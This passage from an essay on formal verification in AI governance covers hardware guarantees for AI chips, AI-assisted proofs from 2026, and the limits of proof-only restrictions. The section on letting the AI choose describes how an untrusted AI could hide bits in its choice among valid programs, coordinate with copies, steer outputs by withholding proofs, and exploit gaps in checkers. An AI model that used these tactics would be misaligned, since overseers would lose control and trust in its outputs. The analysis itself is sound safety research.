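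Tegmark and Omohundro go much further, proposing *provably compliant hardware*, which provably meets a formal specification. An example is a GPU that runs only programs carrying a proof that they meet the rules. Other provable rules would govern who can change those rules, for example by requiring a vote. They compare the result to a law of physics, because a forbidden program couldn't run.

Tegmark and Omohundro list two of this design's requirements as unsolved problems. Engineers would need a mathematical account of physical hardware that limits how far a real device can depart from its model, and a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. The GPU would also need proofs about the AI programs themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are too messy for such proofs, so a strict version would exclude the systems that governments are racing to build. A flexHEG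 needs only an accurate record of what the chip did, a much more realistic goal.

### How much of a real chip anyone has proved

Chip designers check much of their work by simulation, running the design on selected inputs before manufacture. Simulation can't cover everything. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Engineers therefore prove some parts correct instead, and by 2000 they were routinely using automatic solvers for this, according to Tegmark and Omohundro.

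The proportion of a chip's design that has been formally verified varies. In Hickey's AI-directed chip, fewer than a third of the one-bit storage elements came from checked designs. Commercial chips are harder to judge because their designs are mostly proprietary. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control processors on each GPU, and Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that these processors' security logic "appears to be formally verified", but a foreign government could not confirm this. A separate guarantee processor could be small and have an open design, and engineers could verify much more of it.

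Those proofs would cover the chip's design, but an attacker can tamper with the manufactured chip. Many chips check a digital signature before they run new firmware. An attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the check, and the chip may then accept it. The theorem that the logic rejects unsigned firmware is still true, but it applies only while the circuits behave as designed. Designers can make the attack harder by repeating the check several times.

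The enclosure has no comparable theory behind it. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest American rating for tamper resistance. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model was broken, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. Enclosures for AI chips must also let out far more heat than these devices do.

Then there is the factory, which could build something other than the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors pick one finished device in a thousand at random and examine it closely:

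| Altered devices | Chance that inspectors pick at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A secret training run would require many altered devices, so inspecting a sample is a good defence against it if the inspectors can recognize alterations. Sampling is a poor defence against theft, because one altered device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

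Proofs about these devices apply only to chips that have them. To cover the rest, Aarne and Petrie propose that governments register existing AI chips, monitor the factories that make new ones and inspect data centres at random. They concede that it would be very hard to show that no government has a secret data centre, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for such sites. Small hoards of chips would escape detection, but Aarne and Petrie hope that the most dangerous models will always need large ones.

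The device also can't detect how people use a result. If an AI searches a program for vulnerabilities, the computation looks the same whether the AI's owner means to repair or exploit them.

### Spying and vetoes

A guarantee processor would read everything passing in and out of an AI chip, so someone could build hidden spying functions into it. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the whole design open to inspection. If the blocs still don't trust it, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. Aarne and Petrie imagine this raising the added cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. But either bloc could then sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give a different result.

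The power to update the rules is more worrying. If every major government must sign each update, any one of them could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a majority extend the old rules, but then governments could sign strict new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. They suggest keeping each government's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and can't approve two conflicting updates. That property can be stated briefly and exactly, so it is a good candidate for proof.

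Majority decisions carry a different danger, because a coalition could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Fallback rules that always permit small computations could protect small users, although Aarne and Petrie think early versions couldn't include them.

Cheap, reliable monitoring makes it easier for a government to enforce any rule at home, including a bad one. Petrie and colleagues therefore understate the risk when they argue that devices which only report, and enforce nothing, would give governments no coercive power they don't already have.

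### Where the work stood in late 2026

Governments had made the most progress on verifying a much simpler claim, where a chip is located. One method relies on the speed of light. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a trusted server within two milliseconds of the server's request can't be more than 300 kilometres away.

America's proposed Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced processors sold abroad. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Around the start of December, Nvidia announced that it would require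 some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Later that week, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the bill to the annual defence act agreed, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but the bill was not yet law.

The Chip Security Act may not produce much secure hardware. Its March text accepts periodic audits instead, and owners can move smuggled chips before an inspection they expect (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The tracking would also be one-sided, helping Washington keep chips from China but giving Beijing no view of an American data centre.

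Work on the fuller device was at the prototype and grant stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) offered money for flexHEG research, and a philanthropic call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, sought designs usable within one to five years. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a military project that pairs Nvidia GPUs with a "proven" security component, though "proven" here seems to mean established, not mathematically proved.

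There is little time for anything more ambitious. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished their biggest data centres. They also estimate that new chips with a built-in guarantee processor would displace older chips from frontier work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts. For a January 2027 start, that would be between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. A replacement network card, which handles the traffic between servers, could serve as the guarantee processor much sooner, but an attacker could detach it more easily.

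The two governments also had not agreed on anything to check. The dialogue and incident channel they announced in September include no verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement recorded the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither country signed a proposal by 22 other leaders that the United Nations consider a body able to verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

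Researchers can prepare in the meantime. American and Chinese scholars have begun to study the question together, for example in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Petrie and colleagues suggest that even a handful of prototype devices would let rival governments test an AI model together and both trust the result.

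## How much is machine-checked mathematics worth strategically?

Pure mathematics avoids most of these difficulties because checking a proof requires no treaty, factory inspection or model of the physical world. But in the provability-oracle dialogue, Bob doubted that even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would help save the world. In 2026 AI systems proved a lot of new mathematics, including that hypothesis, which gives some evidence on whether he was right.

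### A proof that no one had read

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The positions of these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and a standard formula overestimates this by about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that the error at this size can't exceed about 92,000, and it gives a similar limit for every larger number.

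On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied by a four-page note. Alpöge chose the approach, but he admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

A day later the users and developers of Lean and of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

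1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

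The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis comes very close to meeting the proof-only restriction. People had written the statement before Claude found the proof, and nobody had to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize rules predate AI that could do such work.

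### How well confirmed the other results are

| Claim | Checked in Lean? | Confirmation from outside, to early December |
|---|---|---|
| At least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line (August) | Yes | Two specialists examined the paper, and a third reached the result another way |
| A fluid can reach infinite speed if an outside force acts on it (September) | Yes, but the Lean proof doesn't match the paper | A Cambridge team thinks the Lean proof is right, but mathematicians were still working through the paper |
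| 372 groups of results in many fields (October) | About 42% of the main results | Little so far |
| The equations of Yang–Mills theory are mathematically sound (October) | Yes, in about a million lines | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted it |
| A fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force (November) | It depends on a numerical certificate that the team hasn't released | None reported |

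The August result began when an Anthropic employee, who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude's first 650 ideas failed. In a second session, about 60 Claude agents worked for a day and a half. They combined several earlier lines of research and raised the proved share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Alpöge's proof raised it to 100 percent three months later.

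OpenAI's September result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI claims to have settled two of the statements in the official prize problem, and the central issue is *forcing*, an outside push on the fluid. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), but he and his colleagues showed that the paper contains a different argument. Anyone who learns the argument from the paper is therefore relying on reasoning that Lean never checked.

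The October release shows what happens when people relax the proof-only restriction. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The restriction would have excluded the 58 percent of main results that had no Lean proof, including any that were correct.

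One of the manuscripts claims that the zeta function has no zeros in a region to the right of 7/8. That now follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim is true even if the manuscript's argument is wrong.

### How theorems reach the world

Cryptography is the usual example of a practical use for mathematics once thought useless. Euler proved the theorem behind RSA encryption in the 18th century, but RSA didn't appear until 1977. This use of the theorem required computers and networks, so an earlier proof would not have made it useful any sooner.

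International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Testing for the large primes that RSA needs shows why. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test that is certain to be right if a generalized form of the hypothesis holds, and Alpöge says he has proved that form too. For a 1,024-bit number, the best-known version of Miller's test involves about a million trials. Programs instead run perhaps 40 trials with random values. Each trial has at least a three-in-four chance of detecting a non-prime, so a non-prime passes all 40 with a probability below 1 in 10²⁴. There is little reason to run a million trials to remove that risk. Mathematicians found a fast test that needs no unproved assumption in 2002, and programmers kept using the random one.

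A theorem that people already believed therefore adds little in practice, but a surprising one could add much more. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve certain search problems grows exponentially with their size. Many computer scientists had assumed it was true and stopped looking for much faster methods. But the hypothesis concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, and a method that is faster on large enough problems can still be slower on every problem anyone will ever use it for.

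New algorithms can be useful much sooner. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 method for 2 × 2 matrices twice, takes 7 × 7, or 49. Anyone can check the new method by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they combine to give the 16 entries of the correct answer.

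AlphaEvolve's more valuable discovery was a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers. Google DeepMind said the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity on average. Google measured this saving rather than proving it, because it depends on which jobs people submit.

In optimisation, one theorem mattered because it changed what people looked for. *Linear programming* means choosing quantities, such as how many aircraft to put on each route, to minimise a cost within fixed limits. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the work of solving such a problem needn't grow exponentially with its size. His method was too slow to be useful, but it encouraged others to look for better ones, and Narendra Karmarkar published a practical one five years later.

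In physics and engineering, proofs often come after people no longer need them. Physicists already trust Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, calls the new proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. Aircraft designers similarly check their fluid simulations against wind-tunnel tests. Real air can't reach infinite speed, so the Navier–Stokes results show where the equations stop describing it, and an aircraft is unlikely to meet those conditions.

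Lyapunov functions, the stability certificates described earlier for power lines, are closer to what engineers need. A model from Meta found them for 10.1 percent of randomly generated problems, compared with 2.1 percent for earlier algorithms (Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*). Each function applies to a particular system, so an engineer with that system can use it at once.

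The theory of learning has a weaker record. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a theory of how many examples a learner needs before its success carries over to new cases. Their theory led to support-vector machines, a widely used method, in 1992. Neural networks later overtook them with very little help from theory. In the theory of agents, researchers including Yudkowsky used Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, to prove in 2014 that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. That result came almost 60 years after the theorem and is still theoretical.

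### Whether proofs are the bottleneck

Bob said that most of MIRI's work was thinking up theorems. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of their time on proofs and the rest on finding the right definitions and questions. Instant proofs would then raise their output by only about 11 percent, because 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11.

The reply is that instant proofs would also speed up the other nine tenths of the work. A researcher could try a definition in the morning, learn by noon that it leads to a contradiction, and try another. If that halved the time spent on definitions and questions, output would rise to 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2 times its current level. These figures are invented, but the disagreement is largely about this speedup in the rest of the work, and Bob's estimate of a week or a month doesn't include it.

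The events of 2026 give the reply some support. When a proof takes a mathematician a year, nobody attempts 4,000 problems to see which ones can be solved. OpenAI did, and published roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of ten earlier results. OpenAI didn't say how many failed attempts it had also paid for.

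But those were mostly problems that people had already written down. The August result is better evidence on Bob's point, because Claude was asked for one theorem and produced a different one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that this was further evidence that AI can do interesting research rather than just solve the problems people give it. But producing a different theorem also breaks Bob's rule that people must choose the theorems, which was meant to limit the AI's influence.

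Hickey, who directed the chip project described earlier, ran into the limits of what a large supply of proofs can achieve when he worked on the twin prime conjecture. The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. In 37 days his agents wrote over 320,000 lines of Lean, which is 29 percent of Mathlib's size by the same count. They had a machine-checked proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other on day 8, and one of Chen's theorem, a celebrated 1973 result, on day 10. Hickey's survey in August found no earlier public machine-checked proof of Chen's theorem or of several others, though mathematicians had known for years that all of them were true.

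The agents didn't prove the twin prime conjecture, but they did prove that one well-known method can't. The method, due to James Maynard, looks for primes in a pattern of *k* numbers. Even under a very favourable assumption about how evenly primes are spread, it works only if a quantity called *M*ₖ exceeds 2. A known upper limit on *M*ₖ is *k* ln *k* / (*k* − 1):

| Numbers in the pattern | Upper limit on *M*ₖ |
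|---|---|
| 2 (twin primes) | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 2.01 |

The method therefore fails for twin primes no matter how anyone applies it. The agents also proved that five is the smallest pattern size for which *M*ₖ exceeds 2. Specialists already knew about this obstacle, so the campaign added only certainty. A proof that a method fails can still save a newcomer years of work, and it would be worth much more in a young field where nobody yet knows which methods are hopeless. Somebody would first have to define the method in that field as precisely as Maynard's is defined.

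Hickey's campaign fits Bob's view well, because a large supply of proofs didn't produce the missing idea. The Riemann proof fits it less well, because mathematicians expected that problem to require a new kind of mathematics, and Claude supplied key steps that Alpöge didn't have.

### What the new proofs have led to

So far these results have led mainly to more mathematics. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed Claude's August result by a more intuitive route, then extended it and learned more about how primes are distributed, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI disproof from May has already inspired further work. The Riemann proof turns many results that assumed the hypothesis into theorems.

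Lamzouri could build on Claude's work because he could read it. If an oracle had printed a 1 and destroyed the proof, he would have learned only that the number was right. Even published proofs may not help much if they are unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of the October papers, on a favourite problem of his, so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Mathematicians hope to condense the 17 million lines into something they can follow. That may work, but Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, point out that some long proofs cannot be replaced by much shorter ones within a given system.

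The Riemann proof may have had its largest strategic effect as a warning. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing a huge stock of enriched uranium, and wrote that people had named this theorem in advance as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. But the article also says the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Either way, people are learning about the AI's abilities, and they would learn as much from a proof of an equally hard theorem with no uses.

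None of the reported consequences is a better-defended network or a safer AI system. A few months is too short to expect many consequences, given that Karmarkar's method took five years and RSA took two centuries. But if advanced AI arrives within a decade, most of the theorems of 2026 will be applied too late to affect how it goes. The exceptions will probably be results that quickly lead to algorithms, which don't necessarily favour safety. For example, Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a calculation inside its Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1 percent.

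## How can an output pass its proof and still be dangerous?

A proof shows that an output meets a specification. Neither the output nor the specification includes what someone will use the output for, so a checker can't consider it. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster calculation can be correct and still be harmful in the view of anyone who thinks Gemini is advancing too quickly.

Dangerous outputs can pass a proof check because people asked for something harmful, because the specification left out something important, or because many outputs satisfied the specification and the AI picked a bad one.

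### Asking for something harmful

Suppose engineers require a drone to arrive within one metre of given coordinates in any wind up to 15 metres per second. A controller proved to meet this requirement is as useful for delivering a bomb as for delivering medicine, because the theorem is the same whatever the drone carries. If the drone carries a bomb, the proof makes the weapon more dependable.

Factoring is similar. "Given the product of two different primes, return one of them" looks as harmless as the specification for sorting a list. But RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to factor products of about 600 digits. Anyone with a fast, correct program for numbers of that size could work out other people's private keys.

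A large quantum computer could run such a program, and AI agents have already helped to prove theorems about it. In the work behind *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents studied the literature, wrote Lean code and repaired proofs, while people reviewed the scientific claims. One theorem concerns a quantum algorithm that finds a secret prime behind a 2,048-bit RSA key with a probability of at least two thirds. Each attempt fails at most half the time, so three independent attempts all fail at most one time in eight, well below the one-third limit on failure. The algorithm needs 6,190 *logical qubits* (error-corrected quantum bits) and 8.1 billion *Toffoli gates*, the operations that account for most of the running time.

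This theorem gives attackers little that is new. Zhang and colleagues took the size of the circuit from published papers, and nobody has a quantum computer that could run it. But they see their work as a step towards AI-assisted design of quantum algorithms, and Lean would also accept a proof about an attack that needs far fewer resources.

Abilities such as code-breaking would help their owner acquire money and power, according to *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*. If these abilities became public, they would probably also attract more investment in AI capabilities.

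### What the specification leaves out

Suppose a program compares the password someone types with the stored one. The specification requires it to answer "yes" if all eight characters match and "no" otherwise. The obvious program stops at the first wrong character, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. With lower-case letters only, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords. An attacker who can measure the delay finds the right one letter by letter, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. (In practice they would repeat each guess many times, because the delays are tiny.)

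A specification can also allow behaviour it does not mention. If it covers only the encrypted message that a program returns, the program can pass its proof and still send a copy of the key to a stranger.

Randomness is especially easy to neglect in a specification. A specification might require that every key a program generates can encrypt and decrypt messages. A program that picks its keys from a short list would pass, and an untrusted AI could write one on purpose. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) recalls a similar accident, in which a faulty change that the Debian project made to OpenSSL left attackers able to guess keys.

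Kobeissi has shown that such gaps exist in the verification tool that translates libcrux's Rust code. In his five demonstrations, cryptographic code compiles, passes its tests and translates without a warning, yet has a security flaw. In some cases the translation changes what the program means. In another it is accurate but can't cover the property that matters. An AI under pressure to get something past the checker might search for such a gap, whereas an honest programmer would hit one only by bad luck.

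### Letting the AI choose

If exactly 1,024 (2¹⁰) programs satisfy a specification, an AI that chooses freely among them can convey 10 bits, as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. That is enough to send any two letters of the alphabet to an accomplice, such as another copy of the AI, that numbers the programs the same way.

The AI's choice of program can also do harm without carrying a message. If one of the 1,024 programs has a disastrous side effect, a random pick would select it about 0.1 percent of the time, but a hostile AI could select it every time. Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) gives two examples of what such an AI might get past a filter that admits only valid solutions. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain an encoded threat, and a program that correctly predicts how galaxies move could also be a destructive AI.

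An AI that proposes the theorems as well as proving them has far more room:

| What the AI may choose | Information it can convey |
|---|---|
| Whether to supply a proof | 1 bit |
| One of 1,024 valid programs | 10 bits |
| One of 1,024 valid programs, for each of 100 requests | 1,000 bits |
| A theorem of 1,000 characters, written with 64 symbols | At most 6,000 bits |

Most strings of 1,000 characters aren't theorems, or even grammatical. But even if only one in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ were a theorem the AI could prove, its choice of theorem could still carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 200 letters of text.

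If the AI is allowed to suggest theorems, Yudkowsky worries mainly about what people would build with them. The trap Bob fears in a proposed AI design could be a trick of decision theory, such as *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back a quadrillion dollars. Even if he has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest, the expected repayment is $1,000, so someone who simply maximizes expected money hands over the $100.

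An AI might propose a design for a new AI and prove that the new AI always takes the action with the highest expected value. Although developers might find that theorem reassuring, anyone who made the new AI a large enough promise might be able to control it, including the AI that proposed the design. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, and people who know about it can watch for it. Bob argues that researchers have found several such traps, which is a reason to expect others that nobody has found.

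Forbidding suggestions removes this danger, but it would also exclude valuable results that nobody asked for, such as Claude's August theorem about the zeta function.

### Restricting what comes out

Alice ends with the tightest restriction, which allows the AI only a single yes or no at a fixed time. This limits its output to one bit, but it also prevents the AI from providing a program to anyone who wants one.

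People can recover the program with the bit-by-bit questions described earlier. Christiano estimates that this takes two questions per bit, or two million for a million-bit program. He also describes a much faster method that would need about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. If there were 1,024 valid programs, people would add ten random conditions that each hold for half of all possible programs. Each condition roughly halves the number of valid programs left, so about one, selected by chance, remains after all ten.

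The AI can steer the result by withholding proofs, whether the rule is to add random conditions or to take the shortest valid program. Suppose it wants people to end up with program number 700. It submits a proof only when the question leads to that program. People then receive the program it wanted, so the rule has removed none of the AI's 10 bits.

Christiano hoped to prevent this with incentives. People would use a new AI for each question, destroy it if it failed and reward it if it succeeded. Commenters objected that the AIs could coordinate without communicating, with some accepting destruction so that another could escape. Christiano defended the idea but later added a note that it "doesn't work at all".

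The alternative is to require a proof of every "no", for instance with the interactive proofs described earlier. That closes the loophole but can add a lot of work. The shortest program is also rarely the fastest or the easiest to maintain, and it may not be harmless. If almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity, to use Christiano's example, a cure that nobody had hand-picked probably would too.

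For existing software, a cheaper way to keep the AI from choosing the program is to have it write only the proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes CryptoProver, a system that adds specifications and proofs to cryptographic code already in use without changing the code that runs. People supply a description of what the library's public functions must do and a fixed set of trusted facts. The system completed a full verification in 11.4 hours for $467 in model charges. An AI used this way can't plant anything in the program, but it also doesn't provide any new software. The proof covers only one version of the library's code and leaves out the versions tuned for processors' faster instructions.

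Engineers can fix omissions by improving the specification. To rule out the password leak, they can require the program to execute the same instructions and read the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. The program then always has to compare all eight characters, which takes almost no extra time. *The Last Mile* (2019) describes a framework for writing verified cryptographic programs that run at least as fast as unverified ones, so this protection needn't make software slow.

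However, nobody can list everything a program must not do. It is often easier to list what it may do, such as return one value, and run it in a compartment that blocks everything else. This works much better for a compression routine than for an office assistant that needs access to files and email. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their written standards. Programmers would then not each have to interpret the prose, but an omission in a shared specification would affect everyone who used it.

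### Restricting requests, and selling the results

None of these measures stops a customer from asking for a weapon. Preventing that requires screening the requests or limiting who may make them.

Formal specifications are hard to screen because a customer can hide what they are for. A screener would notice a request to factor a 600-digit number, but software can turn the same problem into a logical formula with millions of variables, and the customer could ask only for values that make the formula true. Honest chip designers also submit enormous formulas, so a screener who refused everything they didn't understand would turn many of them away. A screener who trusted customers' explanations would sometimes be fooled.

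If the seller gives access only to vetted customers, it doesn't have to interpret each formula. But this denies the benefits to everyone else, including many of the small organizations that most need protection. It also doesn't control what customers do afterwards, such as building harmless certified parts into an agent that acts on its own.

Commercial pressure would affect these remedies differently. A company that sells software can't return only "yes" or "no". It could offer the shortest valid program, but a competitor that let its AI choose freely would probably sell faster programs for less. Canonical answers might remain viable where customers want the best solution anyway, such as the cheapest settings for a power grid. Proofs about existing code should sell well, because the customer already has the program and wants assurance about it.

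Customers will also pay for requirements that protect them, such as a bank's requirement that its encryption not leak keys. But somebody ordering a code-breaking program has no reason to pay for restrictions that protect its targets. Screening and vetting protect those targets, but the seller bears the cost and may lose the customer to a less careful rival. Both are therefore unlikely to last without a law or an agreement among sellers, and even then a customer could turn to an open-weight model.

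### The "verified" label

Sellers already use proofs in their advertising. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes the makers of libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". The paper interprets this as a claim that the library is safe to use and free of bugs. That interpretation goes further than the quoted words, but many buyers would probably share it. Kobeissi, whose company published the criticism, uses the term "verification theatre" for the gap between what people claim about verification and what they have proved.

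Labeling a harmful tool "verified" could mislead people even if every claim were accurate. A government could describe a weapon's controller as mathematically verified, and legislators might conclude that the weapon was safe for civilians, when the proof might show only that the controller guides the weapon to its coordinates. A useful label would state the property proved, the assumptions, and the important things nobody proved, but people would still have to decide whether anyone should have the tool.

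### Publishing and exporting dangerous results

Details of a flaw are usually published only some time after the patch. This practice works badly for an attack on a widely used form of encryption, because no single company can issue the patch. Everyone has to move to a different method, which takes years.

Google faced this problem in March 2026, after its researchers found a more efficient quantum attack on *elliptic-curve cryptography*, which protects cryptocurrencies and other systems. One version needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A 2017 estimate for a curve of the same size, which Zhang and colleagues use in their theorem, was 126 billion gates, about 1,400 times as many. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that Google consulted the US government and withheld the circuits.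 It published a *zero-knowledge proof*, in effect only a "yes", which lets others confirm that Google has such circuits without seeing them.

The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out circuits needing similar resources from Google's earlier papers and published them in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney, who had found the improvement behind Google's circuits, congratulates him on slightly reducing the number of Toffoli gates. Gidney had expected the secret to come out within the year. He argues that announcing a secret draws attention to it, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and that violent people learn from the announcement whom to threaten. The code for the zero-knowledge proof also had bugs, since fixed, that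 could have made it accept invalid circuits.

Gidney now favours publishing openly. That is reasonable for an attack that needs a machine nobody has built, because defenders can act on the warning before attackers can use the circuits. Publishing a factoring program that ran on ordinary computers would be much riskier, because attackers could use it the same day.

Governments can also restrict exports. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Their control lists cover weapons software and products designed to break encryption, but generally exempt software and technology already in the public domain. Proving a program correct does not change its purpose or whether it has been published, so there is no obvious reason to treat a verified code-breaking program more leniently than an unverified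 one. An export licence could keep a company from selling that program abroad, but it would achieve little once a researcher in another country had published the algorithm.

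## Which decisive work cannot be certified?

A government deciding whether to license the export of a code-breaking program has to weigh a company's sales against its own security and guess what the buyer will do. A proof that the program works doesn't help with either. Much of the work that could change how the arrival of advanced AI goes requires similar judgment. It includes choosing problems, deciding whether a line of research is worth continuing, interpreting surprising experiments and advising on strategy. Nobody can write a formal specification of a good answer, so an AI has no theorem to prove, and the proof-only restriction blocks its answer.

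This is probably the most serious objection to the restriction, because it would stand even if proofs cost nothing and every checker were perfect.

### Why there is nothing to prove

Four obstacles can leave a task without a usable specification, and each has a different remedy:

- **Nobody has formalised the goal.** People may recognise a promising idea when they see one and still be unable to define "promising". Somebody may eventually find a definition, as mathematicians did for "continuous".
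- **Nobody knows the facts.** "This drug cures at least half of the patients who take it" is a precise claim, but nobody can derive it from what biologists know about the body. It takes an experiment to find out.
- **The result shows only years later.** Whether a safety method will work on an AI system built in 2035 is a factual question too, but no experiment that anyone can run today will settle it.
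- **People dispute the standard.** Two people who agree on all the facts can disagree about how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for faster medical progress. A proof can show that a plan meets one person's standard, but it can't show that the other person should accept that standard.

Here is how the obstacles affect three tasks that people might want a powerful AI to do:

| | Picking an alignment research agenda | Advising a government in a crisis | Designing a drug programme |
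|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mostly informal, since "an AI that doesn't deceive people" has no agreed definition | Partly formal: "no hospital runs out of fuel" is easy to specify, "avoid escalation" isn't | Mostly formal, since trials measure outcomes that researchers fix in advance |
| Facts | Whether findings about today's models carry over to stronger ones | Who is responsible, and how they would respond | Whether the drug works in people |
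| Delay | Years | Hours for some effects, years for others | Often ten years or more |
| Standard | Researchers disagree about which work is any good | Ministers, voters and allies have different priorities | Some disagreement about acceptable side effects |

The research agenda is the worst case because it faces all four obstacles in full. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that some people consider conceptual work almost the only alignment research that matters, while others consider it basically irrelevant. The drug programme is held up mainly by unknown facts and the time needed to learn them, so a better specification language would do little for it.

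### When part of the work becomes instant

Few jobs consist entirely of judgement. A drug programme involves a lot of calculation, and alignment researchers spend much of their time programming. *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

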